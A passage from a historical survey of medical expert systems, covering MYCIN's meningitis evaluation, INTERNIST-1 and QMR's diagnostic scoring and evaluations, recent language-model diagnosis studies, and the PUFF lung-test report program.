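| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
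| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, at 65% against a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty members. Its lead over the best of them was only two ratings out of 80, which is too small to mean much. Yu and colleagues' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good (p < 0.01), but it did not show that MYCIN was better than any given specialist. The study also had only ten cases, because rating 100 prescriptions for complicated patients was already a lot to ask of the evaluators. It supports the conclusion that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists, who were good enough that three of the five would have qualified as evaluators themselves.

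In 1979, however, a graduate student, Reed Letsinger, reanalysed the data and treated the evaluators' own recommendations as further prescriptions for the other evaluators to judge. Half of the evaluators scored higher than any of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could have turned the page and read the ten prescriptions before making their own recommendations.

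The study also tested only part of what a physician does. The specialists worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN, so they could not examine the patient or ask for missing information. Someone else had already taken the history and decided which facts to record. This was the right way to compare drug choices fairly, but it left the earlier evaluator's objection unanswered, because the study could not show whether seeing the patient mattered.

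### Three cases without a majority

MYCIN failed to win over a majority of the evaluators in three cases, and in each it had prescribed penicillin alone.

The first patient had meningococcal meningitis. Four evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's treatment not acceptable. Majority approval required five votes, so the four-to-four split counted as a failure. The second patient had a group B streptococcus, for which most evaluators preferred ampicillin and gentamicin. The third had *Listeria*, and most evaluators again used two drugs.

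In all three cases penicillin would have been effective against the organism that the laboratory eventually found, but neither the program nor the evaluators who objected had that result when they chose a treatment. A second drug protects the patient if the first guess about the organism is wrong, but it also adds to the risk of side effects and of a further infection by organisms that survive the treatment. How much risk to accept for that protection is partly a question of values, and more information about these three patients' symptoms would not necessarily have settled it.

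The physicians who had treated the ten patients were more cautious than MYCIN, which prescribed fewer drugs. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. Their treatment and MYCIN's both covered every treatable organism, and a majority of evaluators accepted each in seven of the ten cases.

### No agreed right answer

MYCIN's builders counted its advice as correct if it agreed with experts, even if both later turned out to be mistaken. They considered judging each treatment by whether it worked, but rejected this for good reasons. Patients sometimes die despite the best available treatment and sometimes recover despite the wrong one. The organism that the laboratory finally identifies does not show whether the prescription was reasonable either. If MYCIN recommended drugs for four likely bacteria and the culture grew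 a rare fifth that no expert expected, it would be odd to call the program wrong and the experts right.

The two standards gave different results. The fifth faculty member covered every treatable organism in all ten cases, yet the evaluators accepted fewer than half of their prescriptions.

Agreement with experts is only a useful standard if the experts agree with each other, and Letsinger found that they often did not. Two evaluators chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, because the evaluators accepted a little over half of all prescriptions. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than two-thirds of the evaluators agreed on a verdict.

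Letsinger tested several explanations for the evaluators' disagreement, but none accounted for much of it. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across cases and prescribers, so a few unusual ones had not caused most of it. Differences in strictness between evaluators explained almost nothing, and there were only slight signs of two schools of thought. Carelessness played a small part. In 37 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator either rejected a treatment identical to his own or gave different verdicts on identical treatments. Some of these inconsistencies came from the evaluators seeing the doses and considering them when asked to judge only the choice of drug, rather than from carelessness.

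The ten cases were difficult, and in six of them a smear of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord had shown no organisms. Yu and colleagues thought routine cases would have produced more agreement, which seems likely. But difficult cases are presumably the ones for which a physician would want a consultation.

The 75% approval rate had disappointed MYCIN's builders, who were aiming for 90%, but Stanford's own specialists could not reach 90% either. Because the evaluators disagreed, better rules would not have removed the need for someone to choose. A program that agreed perfectly with four of them on the meningococcal case would have been unacceptable to the other four. MYCIN produced one preferred treatment, and the physician still had to decide whether to be more cautious.

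### Why hospitals did not use it

The builders began with what they later called the "better mousetrap" theory, that others would adopt a program if it performed well on a problem that physicians demonstrably handled badly. In *Major Lessons from This Work* they describe this theory as naive and give several reasons why the program was not adopted.

A MYCIN consultation took longer than telephoning a specialist. It usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the number rose as the knowledge base grew. Few physicians wanted to type that much, and some of what they had to type was already stored on other computers in the same building. The builders were willing to run cables between the machines but could not justify the expense for a research program. Physicians also could not begin with the two or three facts that seemed most important, because the program controlled the choice and order of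 questions.

MYCIN also needed hardware that hospital wards and doctors' offices did not have. It ran in Interlisp, a programming language that required the kind of computer found in research laboratories, and the group did not want to rewrite a large program for smaller machines.

Both of these were obstacles to using the program at all, and cheaper computers and better connections would in time reduce them. MYCIN's narrow range is more relevant to why a physician would still have had to finalise its advice. The program covered bacteremia and meningitis, and took account of a patient's other illnesses only where a rule linked them to infection or to the choice of drug. Conditions as different as alcoholism, sickle-cell disease and suppressed immunity could all be entered under a single question about whether the patient was a compromised host. The 1975 version used 65 attributes in total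 to describe the patient, the cultures, the organisms and the drugs, and Shortliffe himself called it dubious to assume that these included everything clinically relevant. A physician who was also treating the patient's heart failure would have had to work out without the program's help how the two treatments affected each other.

MYCIN also assessed the patient's condition only at the time of the consultation. Treatment for a severe infection normally changes over the following days, as cultures grow and the patient improves or gets worse. If a physician had started two drugs as a precaution, someone had to stop one of them once the laboratory identified the organism. MYCIN could give new advice in another consultation, but it did not monitor the patient in between.

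Nobody knew whether using MYCIN would help patients. Yu and colleagues listed its effect on care, its cost, its acceptability to physicians and its legal implications as open questions. *The Problem of Evaluation* divides the development of an expert system into nine stages. The fourth is a structured test of performance, which MYCIN passed, and the fifth is a test of whether users will accept the program. The group had planned from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but never did.

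The group stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978, partly for reasons that had little to do with the program. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, it could find money only for the computer science, and by 1977 its medical collaborators were moving on to other things. The physicians it dealt with every day worked in a teaching hospital with specialists close at hand, and either did not need the program or did not want it. The group had little contact with physicians elsewhere who might have needed it.

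Physicians kept the decision partly because no ward ever had MYCIN, not because they had tried it and rejected it. The meningitis study does not show what they would have done with its advice on a ward.

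## Diagnosis across internal medicine: INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1 was designed to cover all of internal medicine, including patients with several diseases at once, whereas MYCIN covered two kinds of infection. In a test on difficult published cases, it found almost as many of the diagnoses as the patients' own physicians had. Its builders still concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use, and some of them later rebuilt it as a reference tool that left the diagnosis to the physician.

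INTERNIST-1 began with Jack Myers, who chaired the University of Pittsburgh's department of medicine until 1970 and was known nationally for solving cases that other physicians could not. Myers writes in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he turned to computers because internal medicine had grown too large for anyone to remember, and because busy physicians often failed to think of an unusual disease even when they knew the facts that pointed to it. He explained his reasoning on dozens of published cases to the computer scientist Harry Pople, who wrote programs to imitate it.

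### Describing a patient in 3,550 terms

A consultation began with the user typing in the patient's symptoms, medical history, physical signs and test results, together called findings. INTERNIST-1 accepted only the exact wording of its own vocabulary of about 3,550 terms, such as ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reproduces a consultation about a woman over 55 with liver disease, in which the user entered 50 findings that she had and 15 that she did not. Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, later wrote in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that a typical case took the user 60 to 90 minutes, including translating the patient's record into the program's terms and waiting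 while the program worked.

The vocabulary could not express the order of events. All the findings went into a single list, whether they had appeared that morning or ten years earlier. Miller illustrates this with two patients. The first has acute appendicitis. The pain starts around the navel and moves to the lower right of the abdomen several hours later, and a fever follows within hours. The second has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, with long-standing pain in the lower right and fever, and only later develops pain around the navel. Once coded, the two patients looked the same except that one had "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic". A physician who heard both histories would be unlikely to confuse them, but they differ mainly in sequence and pace, which the user could not enter.

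The builders could sometimes work around this by creating a term that included a time, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before the onset of hepatitis B. But someone had to foresee each useful combination and add it to the vocabulary.

Coding also varied from person to person. When different people entered the same printed case histories into QMR, the program's successor, they differed more in the findings they recorded as absent than in those they recorded as present. This could affect the diagnosis, because INTERNIST-1 counted a finding recorded as absent against any disease that usually produces it but ignored findings the user left out.

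### Three numbers for each finding

The knowledge base held profiles of more than 500 diseases and took 15 person-years to build. Each profile listed the findings that physicians had reported in patients with the disease. Myers required reports of a finding from at least two independent groups before including it, so the knowledge came from the medical literature as well as from his own experience.

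The program used three numbers to weigh a finding. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding should make a physician think of a particular disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with that disease have the finding. Import, also from 1 to 5, measured how badly the finding needed an explanation, regardless of the disease. For example, a massively enlarged spleen had an import of 5, and loss of appetite had a 1.

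Fever in alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, shows why evoking strength and frequency had to be separate. Its frequency is 4 because a large majority of these patients have a fever, but its evoking strength is 0 because so many other diseases cause fever.

The program converted these grades into points on scales that rose steeply:

| Grade | Evoking strength, if the disease explains a finding | Frequency, if an expected finding is absent | Import, if the disease leaves a finding unexplained |
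|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The worked example below uses grades from the real profile of alcoholic hepatitis, but the patient is invented and has far fewer findings than a real patient would. Mallory bodies are clumps of protein in liver cells, and spider angiomata are small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin.

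| Finding | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory bodies in a liver biopsy: present | evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Spider angiomata: present | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Fever: absent | frequency 4 | −15 |
| A finding not in the profile: present | import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 5 |

A fever would have added only 1 point, but its absence subtracts 15. The unexplained finding subtracts 10 points whether a second disease caused it or someone forgot to include it in the profile. Myers considered such omissions particularly troublesome because the program treated any finding missing from a profile as one that the disease does not cause.

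### From scores to a diagnosis

A score of 5 was meaningful only in comparison with the scores of competing diseases. INTERNIST-1 had to work out which diseases were competing before it could measure how far the leading one was ahead.

INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. Suppose a patient has three findings. Disease A explains the first two, and disease B explains only the first. Adding B to A explains nothing further, so they compete. Disease C explains only the third finding. A and C together explain all three, so the patient may have both, and the program would set C aside until it had dealt with A. This rule let the program diagnose several diseases in one patient, which one that treated all diseases as competitors could not do well.

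The program concluded the leading diagnosis if it had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. The builders chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that establishes a disease by itself. The program could therefore conclude alcoholic hepatitis with a score of 5 if the nearest competitor had −85, but it would not conclude a disease with 200 points if a competitor had 120.

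If the leading disease's score was not far enough ahead, the program printed questions. When the lead was 46 to 89 points, it asked about findings highly specific to the leading disease. When five or more other diseases were within 45 points, it asked about findings common in those diseases, so that negative answers might eliminate some of them. When fewer diseases were that close, it chose questions that would separate their scores. It asked all its questions about the patient's history and physical examination before moving on to expensive or risky tests. If it ran out of useful questions and the evidence was still inconclusive, it could list the competing diseases in order of score and leave the choice to the physician.

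After diagnosing a disease, the program removed all the findings that the disease could explain, gave extra points to related diseases and started again on the remaining findings. For example, once it had diagnosed alcoholic hepatitis, it would give 40 extra points to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that liver failure can cause, which is as many as a finding with an evoking strength of 4 would add. The program could not withdraw a conclusion if later answers contradicted it, so a mistake early in the consultation could affect everything that followed.

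In the sample consultation, the program first had to distinguish chronic active hepatitis from primary biliary cirrhosis, another liver disease. It printed a question about the woman's cholesterol, but the published case did not give the result. After a few negative answers, it concluded hepatitis. It then concluded that she had a build-up of fluid in her abdomen and turned to hepatic encephalopathy. This required a spinal fluid test, which nobody had done. With no other useful questions left, the program relaxed its criteria and concluded encephalopathy anyway. The user stopped it there because it had covered the major diagnoses. Otherwise it would have looked for causes of her arthritis and pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining of the lungs.

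### The 1982 evaluation

For their first systematic test, Miller and colleagues used case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each, an invited physician, the discussant, works through a difficult case in front of colleagues before a pathologist presents the diagnosis. The team chose cases from 1969 because they had not used any from that year during development. They gave the program only the information that the discussant had received, and did not change the knowledge base during the test.

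Only 19 of the first 42 cases that year qualified, because the team excluded any case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case has three such diagnoses, the chance that the knowledge base includes all three is at best about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, close to the proportion that qualified.

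The exclusion was reasonable in a test of how well the program used the knowledge it had, but the 23 excluded cases matter for practical use. In those cases, the program could not have found every major diagnosis, because it could only consider the diseases it contained. A physician would have had to recognise that the right answer might be missing.

The 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total. A diagnosis counted as definitive if the program or physician stated it outright, and as tentative if it came first in an unresolved list of possible diagnoses.

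| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct, of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnoses, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The difference of three diagnoses between the program and the clinicians is too small to show that either was better. The discussants' lead of ten over the program is more substantial. The cases were also difficult for doctors, since the clinicians, the discussant or both missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed. INTERNIST-1 named diseases that the patient did not have about as often as the doctors did, 11 times compared with 13 each for the clinicians and the discussants.

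The program had one advantage over the physicians, because its knowledge base dated from about 1981 and they had worked with the medicine of 1969. This advantage was probably small, since Miller later estimated that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1 to 3% a year. As in MYCIN's meningitis study, physicians had already collected and written up the findings, so the evaluation did not test whether an ordinary physician could have entered the right ones for a newly arrived patient.

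### Where the program went wrong

Some of the errors came from faulty entries in the knowledge base, such as a missing finding or a wrong grade, which the team could correct one at a time. Others came from how the program represented and handled diseases, and adding more profiles would not have fixed them.

The most common problem, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the patient had hypokalemia, a low level of potassium in the blood. INTERNIST-1 diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy and attributed the hypokalemia to it, because hypokalemia was on that disease's profile. But low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program had reversed cause and effect. The profiles listed the factors that predispose a patient to a disease together with the disease's effects, without distinguishing them. Once the program had diagnosed encephalopathy,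 it removed the potassium result from consideration and did not look for a separate cause, as it should have.

In another case, something was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it could have been either a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver. A physician can use the position of the organs to help decide, but INTERNIST-1 could not, and it wrongly diagnosed a hepatoma, a liver tumour, instead of pancreatitis. The program also failed twice because it did not adequately account for severity, once with a low potassium level and once with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, that had spread through the body.

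The program also counted related findings as separate evidence, as MYCIN could. A patient with a high blood level of one form of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, usually has it in the urine as well. INTERNIST-1 awarded points for both, which favoured the most common explanation. And because it worked on one group of competing diseases at a time, it could not take into account how several problems fitted together until it had already made a diagnosis for one of them.

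This helps to explain why Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use despite a score close to the clinicians'. They had never meant the published cases to validate it for this, and said a further trial would have to compare its accuracy, cost and danger to patients with those of physicians. In the meantime, someone would have had to check both whether each diagnosis was plausible and which findings the program had used it to explain. For the patient with low potassium, the diagnosis of encephalopathy could be sensible and still leave a second problem undetected.

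### CADUCEUS and the return to causes

Pople's proposed successor, CADUCEUS, was supposed to reason about causes by inserting intermediate states between findings and diseases. For instance, an abnormality in how the body handles bilirubin would explain both the blood and urine results, so the program would no longer count the same abnormality twice. It could attribute a finding to a disease only if it had established the state that produced the finding.

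Pople's first program for the project, in 1971, contained a good deal of knowledge about anatomy and physiology, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and it often got stuck in loops. The team made INTERNIST-1 workable by leaving out most of that knowledge, which might have prevented many of the program's errors in 1982.

The second attempt, CADUCEUS, ran into a shortage of information. Medical publications had no standard way of recording how a disease develops or how severe its findings are, and few case series tried to record either, so part of what INTERNIST-1 lacked was not available in the literature. In 1984 the project expected CADUCEUS to need another five to ten years. Myers eventually remarked that he had already spent a person-decade on the knowledge base and did not have another person-century left.

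Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, also thought that programs of this type were unsuitable as consultants. They added a further failure to those found in the 1982 evaluation, which was that such programs could not recognise how another disease or an earlier treatment changes the way a disease appears. They thought INTERNIST-1's knowledge base could be useful as a reference work and a source of checklists. The lists of possible diagnoses were usually too long to narrow the search much, but they could help a physician avoid overlooking something. They also pointed out that a program can criticise a physician's plan far more easily than it can produce one.

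### Quick Medical Reference

Miller and Myers took this more modest route in the mid-1980s with Quick Medical Reference (QMR). They kept the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base, moved it to personal computers and gave the physician a set of tools to use in any order. INTERNIST-1 had required an account on a research computer at Stanford, which few practising physicians could get.

At its simplest level, QMR worked as an electronic textbook. A physician could look up the findings that best support a suspicion of lupus, an autoimmune disease, or list the diseases that most resemble gout. A second group of tools combined several findings. In Miller's example, a patient has a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining,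 at the top. A physician who already had a diagnosis in mind could enter it and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were absent and which ones would be worth checking next. The third level still offered full case analysis in the style of INTERNIST-1.

Physicians could type abbreviations, such as PAI ABD RUQ for pain in the right upper abdomen. Myers acknowledged that QMR still did not deal satisfactorily with time, but this mattered less than before because the physician knew the order in which the symptoms had appeared and could pass over any suggestion that did not fit. The 135 possibilities were useful only to someone able to make that judgement.

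### The "Greek Oracle"

The redesign became the basis for a wider criticism of early expert systems. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that developers had adopted an overambitious model of how a program should help with diagnosis, and that this partly explained why so few physicians had accepted the results. Fred Masarie had written much of QMR with Miller, so they were criticising a model that their own project had followed.

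In the oracle model, a physician who cannot solve a case takes it to the program, answers its questions and waits for a diagnosis. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed with the two main objections to this model, although his own program, MYCIN, had worked in much the same way. The model made poor use of physicians' skill in observing patients, because physicians could report only what the program had a question or a term for. The model also gave physicians too little control over which parts of the program's knowledge to use, and when.

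Miller and Masarie's alternative assumed that a physician with a hard case usually needs help with one part of it. Miller argued in the same year that people, not machines, understand patients' problems, and he later pointed out that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case becomes difficult. His 2002 lecture, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, describes the physician as the system's pilot and the program as a catalyst. He therefore thought that a fair evaluation should measure how well the physician and the program do together, and whether each does better with the other than alone.

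The argument is convincing about INTERNIST-1, because a physician at the bedside could often have corrected its worst errors. It explains less well why physicians did not adopt such programs. QMR dropped the oracle model and went on sale in the early 1990s, but still disappeared from the market about a decade later. Miller attributes this to buyers receiving too little training. At demonstrations for the American College of Physicians, even highly capable clinicians could not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture, and needed individual teaching on problems of their own.

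Physician control also does not solve one of the problems Myers started with. A physician who has not thought of an unusual disease may see no reason to consult a program, especially if a common diagnosis already seems to fit.

### Four programs on 105 cases

In 1994 ten expert clinicians tested QMR and three other commercial programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. Each program received the findings in its own vocabulary and returned a ranked list of diagnoses. The experts made their own lists for comparison.

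The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program. No program scored best on every measure. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable, and only 19 to 37% of the programs' suggestions were relevant. But each program also proposed about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant.

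These results support using the programs as checklists much more than as oracles. The two extra diagnoses are valuable, since Myers had wanted a computer to suggest possibilities that physicians had neglected. But to benefit from them, the physician had to pick them out of a list of mostly irrelevant entries. The investigators therefore recommended the programs for physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the rest. They had not tested whether physicians could do this, so the study did not answer the question that Miller considered most important.

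### Published hard cases in 2025 and 2026

AI systems working alone now match or outperform physicians on written accounts of difficult cases. These systems use large language models, which accept ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate the patient's findings into a fixed list of terms. For example, they can take a description of pain that began at the navel and moved to the lower right as a physician would write it.

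Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, tested CaBot on the same series of cases that INTERNIST-1 had attempted. CaBot combines a language model with a search of medical literature and writes a full discussion of each case. Its final diagnoses were as accurate as the discussants'. Five physicians then read 62 discussions of 31 cases, half by CaBot and half by the original discussants, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly only 26% of the time and rated CaBot's discussions more highly. In 1982, the discussants had found ten more diagnoses than INTERNIST-1.

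The models may have seen some of the published cases, with their answers, during training. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases, which makes this less of a concern. They also gave CaBot the referral letters of 72 patients whose illnesses other physicians had been unable to diagnose. It named the right broad category of disease in 69% of cases and the specific disease or gene in 64%. For 46 of these patients, though, CaBot's answer was compared with a diagnosis that was only suggested. In a group of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 31%. That is still impressive for patients who had already been investigated extensively, but it is much lower than 64%.

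A complete case report also contains the results of decisions about what to ask and which tests to order. When Buckley and colleagues released the information in stages, OpenAI's o3 model had the right diagnosis somewhere on its list in only 27% of cases after the first stage. Its accuracy had risen 28 percentage points by the fifth.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how Microsoft's researchers turned 304 cases from the series into simulated consultations. The physician or AI system had to choose questions and tests, and a separate language model supplied the findings. Microsoft's system solved up to 85.5% of the cases, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives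 a later figure of 83%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

The physicians in that comparison were generalists, whereas INTERNIST-1 had competed with a hospital's own clinicians and with invited discussants, so the choice of participants partly explains the size of the gap. Even so, the system directed the questioning, as the oracle programs had, rather than only interpreting findings that someone else had selected. It did this well, although no real patients answered its questions.

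A study published in *Science* in April 2026 used emergency department records from a Boston hospital rather than published cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked from the same limited records physicians had at the time. It received only text, while a clinician can also use images, sounds and the patient's behaviour. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

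## Reports drafted by a program and signed by a physician

Interpreting a laboratory test was much easier for a program than conducting a consultation. Someone had to collect a patient's findings and translate them into INTERNIST-1's vocabulary, whereas PUFF started from breathing-test measurements already stored in a computer at Pacific Medical Center.

Aikins and colleagues chose the task partly for this reason, and they describe other advantages. Lung specialists could interpret the tests from the patient's history and a single laboratory's measurements, without knowledge of other diseases, which MYCIN had needed but lacked. Specialists also worded their interpretations similarly across patients, so standard sentences could cover most reports. The laboratory produced these reports every day, and its staff were already used to computers.

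The hospital's lung physiologists had been considering such a program for several years but had struggled to reduce their criteria to a straightforward algorithm. They found it easier to state the criteria as production rules, using a tool called EMYCIN.

### MYCIN without the medicine

EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. It kept MYCIN's backward chaining and certainty factors, and it could still continue when some facts were missing and explain its reasoning. *The Emycin Manual* (Van Melle, Scott and colleagues) describes it as a system for building rule-based consultants, one class of expert program. Developers supplied the rules for their own field. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (Van Melle, 1979) reports that they had already done so in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

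The PUFF team had a small experimental system within a few months. The EMYCIN version eventually held 64 rules and 59 "clinical parameters" (the measurements, patient details and intermediate conclusions that the rules referred to). The team translated these rules into the programming language BASIC for the hospital's own minicomputer, where the program could read the measurements from a file.

The hospital's computer staff could maintain the new version themselves, and it grew to 400 rules. However, the two versions became incompatible, and a change to one was sometimes difficult to make in the other.

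### From measurements to a draft

Aikins and colleagues reproduce one of the program's reports, for a 69-year-old woman tested in May 1980. The equipment measured how much air her lungs held, how fast she could blow it out and how well gas passed from her lungs into her blood. The report gave the results as percentages of the values predicted for a healthy person like her. Her forced vital capacity, the total volume she could blow out in one hard breath, was 2.3 litres, or 86% of the predicted value. Her mid-expiratory flow, the speed of the air during the middle half of that breath, was 0.7 litres per second, or only 39%.

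One of the 64 original rules, RULE011, uses these two measurements. In slightly plainer English it runs:

> If mid-expiratory flow is between 35% and 45% of the predicted value and forced vital capacity is above 80%, or if mid-expiratory flow is between 25% and 35% and forced vital capacity is below 80%, then there is suggestive evidence (0.5) that the obstructive airways disease is moderate, and the findings definitely (1.0) include: "Reduced mid-expiratory flow indicates moderate airway obstruction."

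Obstructive airways disease narrows the airways and slows the air breathed out. The woman's results satisfy the first pair of conditions, so the rule would supply evidence about severity and a ready-made sentence for the report. The second pair presumably allows for patients whose flow is lower partly because they blow out less air in total. If her vital capacity had been 79% and her flow the same, RULE011 would not have applied, and another rule would have had to grade the obstruction.

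The report depended on more than one rule. The hospital's version combined her mid-expiratory flow with two other signs of obstruction and printed that they suggested a "moderately severe" case, a stronger term than RULE011 would have produced. Because her lungs were also overinflated and transferred gas poorly, the program diagnosed emphysema, a disease that destroys the small air sacs. The draft listed the measurements, the interpretation and the diagnosis, in that order. It then went to a specialist to check and a physician to sign.

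Aikins and colleagues also reproduce a report that a physician had dictated for the same woman four years earlier, when nearly all her measurements were the same. Both reports diagnose moderately severe obstruction of the emphysematous type, but they differ on how she responded to a bronchodilator, a drug that widens the airways. In both years, the volume she could blow out in the first second rose from 1.5 to 1.6 litres after she took it. The physician called this "virtually no change". The program's report described "moderate improvement" in her air flow, although its conclusion called the drug only slightly useful. The difference could matter to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

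### Agreement with two physicians

The team developed the rules on 107 cases from the laboratory's files, chosen to represent the lung diseases and their degrees of severity. It kept revising the rules and rerunning the cases until the contributing expert was satisfied that the program's interpretations agreed with his own. It then froze the program and tested it on 144 new cases. The contributing expert and a physician from another medical centre interpreted the same cases separately.

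Two diagnoses counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one grade of severity, so mild disease agreed with moderate but not with severe. Normal and mild did not count as agreeing. By this measure, the program's diagnoses agreed with those of its contributing expert 96% of the time and with those of the outside physician 89% of the time. The two physicians agreed with each other on 92% of diagnoses.

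The outside physician thus agreed with the program almost as often as with a human colleague, which is a good result even by a generous measure. The program also resembled its contributing expert more closely than the other physician did. That is what one would expect after he had approved its answers on the first 107 cases, and the number of times each of the three made a diagnosis shows how much of his judgment it had taken over:

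| Diagnosis | Contributing expert | Outside physician | PUFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 26 | 30 |
| Obstructive airways disease | 79 | 85 | 89 |
| Restrictive lung disease | 52 | 45 | 55 |
| Diffusion defect | 53 | 35 | 52 |

Some patients had more than one disease, so the columns add up to more than 144. The physicians differed most over diffusion defects, in which too little gas passes between the lungs and the blood. The contributing expert diagnosed 53, PUFF 52 and the outside physician 35. Colleagues who shared the outside physician's view would have had to remove that diagnosis from at least 17 of the 144 drafts. The study cannot show which physician was right, because it compared opinions without independent evidence of what was wrong with the patients' lungs.

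### What an unedited draft shows

PUFF could not compare results from different visits, so a specialist had to find the old results of the woman with emphysema and add a sentence saying that her lungs had hardly changed in four years. This was good news, because emphysema usually gets worse.

A later version could have closed this gap by storing and comparing old results, but another limitation was harder to remove. PUFF had no description of a typical case of each disease, so it could not detect when a patient departed from the pattern in some important way, or flag the drafts that needed careful attention. At ten patients a day, perhaps one or two drafts would need a change, and the specialist had to read all ten to find them. The builders had expected this, and wrote that the staff "would not be displaced by this tool".

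Specialists passed about 85% of the drafts unchanged, but that figure is an imperfect measure of accuracy. An unedited draft is good evidence that the specialist saw nothing that had to be corrected, but weaker evidence that the specialist would have written the same thing. Someone who would have dictated "moderate" may leave "moderately severe" alone if the difference seems too small to matter. The specialist may also have been in a hurry or swayed by the program's wording. The hospital could have tested for this by asking a second specialist to interpret some of the same tests without seeing the drafts, but Aikins and colleagues report no such check on the routine cases.

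The test on 144 cases partly makes up for this, since the physicians there worked separately and still mostly agreed with the program. Together, the two results make it likely that most of the unedited drafts were sound by the hospital's own standards. The staff accepted PUFF partly because checking a draft took less of their time than analysing the results and dictating a report. A stricter routine, in which a specialist interpreted every test before looking at the draft, would have lost that saving and defeated much of the program's purpose.

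### Adjusting the draft to its reader

The share of unedited drafts was lower for Micropuff, a program of the same kind for personal computers. Robert Fallat, a co-author of the PUFF paper, and Michael Snow found that physicians accepted 75% of its interpretations without modification. *Pulmonary diagnostic system*, a patent by Snow, Tyler and colleagues for a more flexible program, attributes much of the difficulty to differences between physicians. Experts may disagree about whether a measurement is abnormal, or whether an abnormality is serious enough to merit attention. Even the names of lung conditions vary between physicians and regions of the country.

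The program let each physician change the criteria. In one of the patent's examples, the normal range for a measurement runs from 80% to 120% of the predicted value. If the predicted lung capacity is 5 litres, anything from 4 to 6 litres is normal. If a physician preferred a range of 85% to 115%, the limits would become 4.25 and 5.75 litres, and a result of 4.1 litres would change from normal to abnormal. The physician could also move the boundaries between "minimal", "moderately severe" and other grades, and reword the standard sentences, for example by replacing "disease" with "defect".

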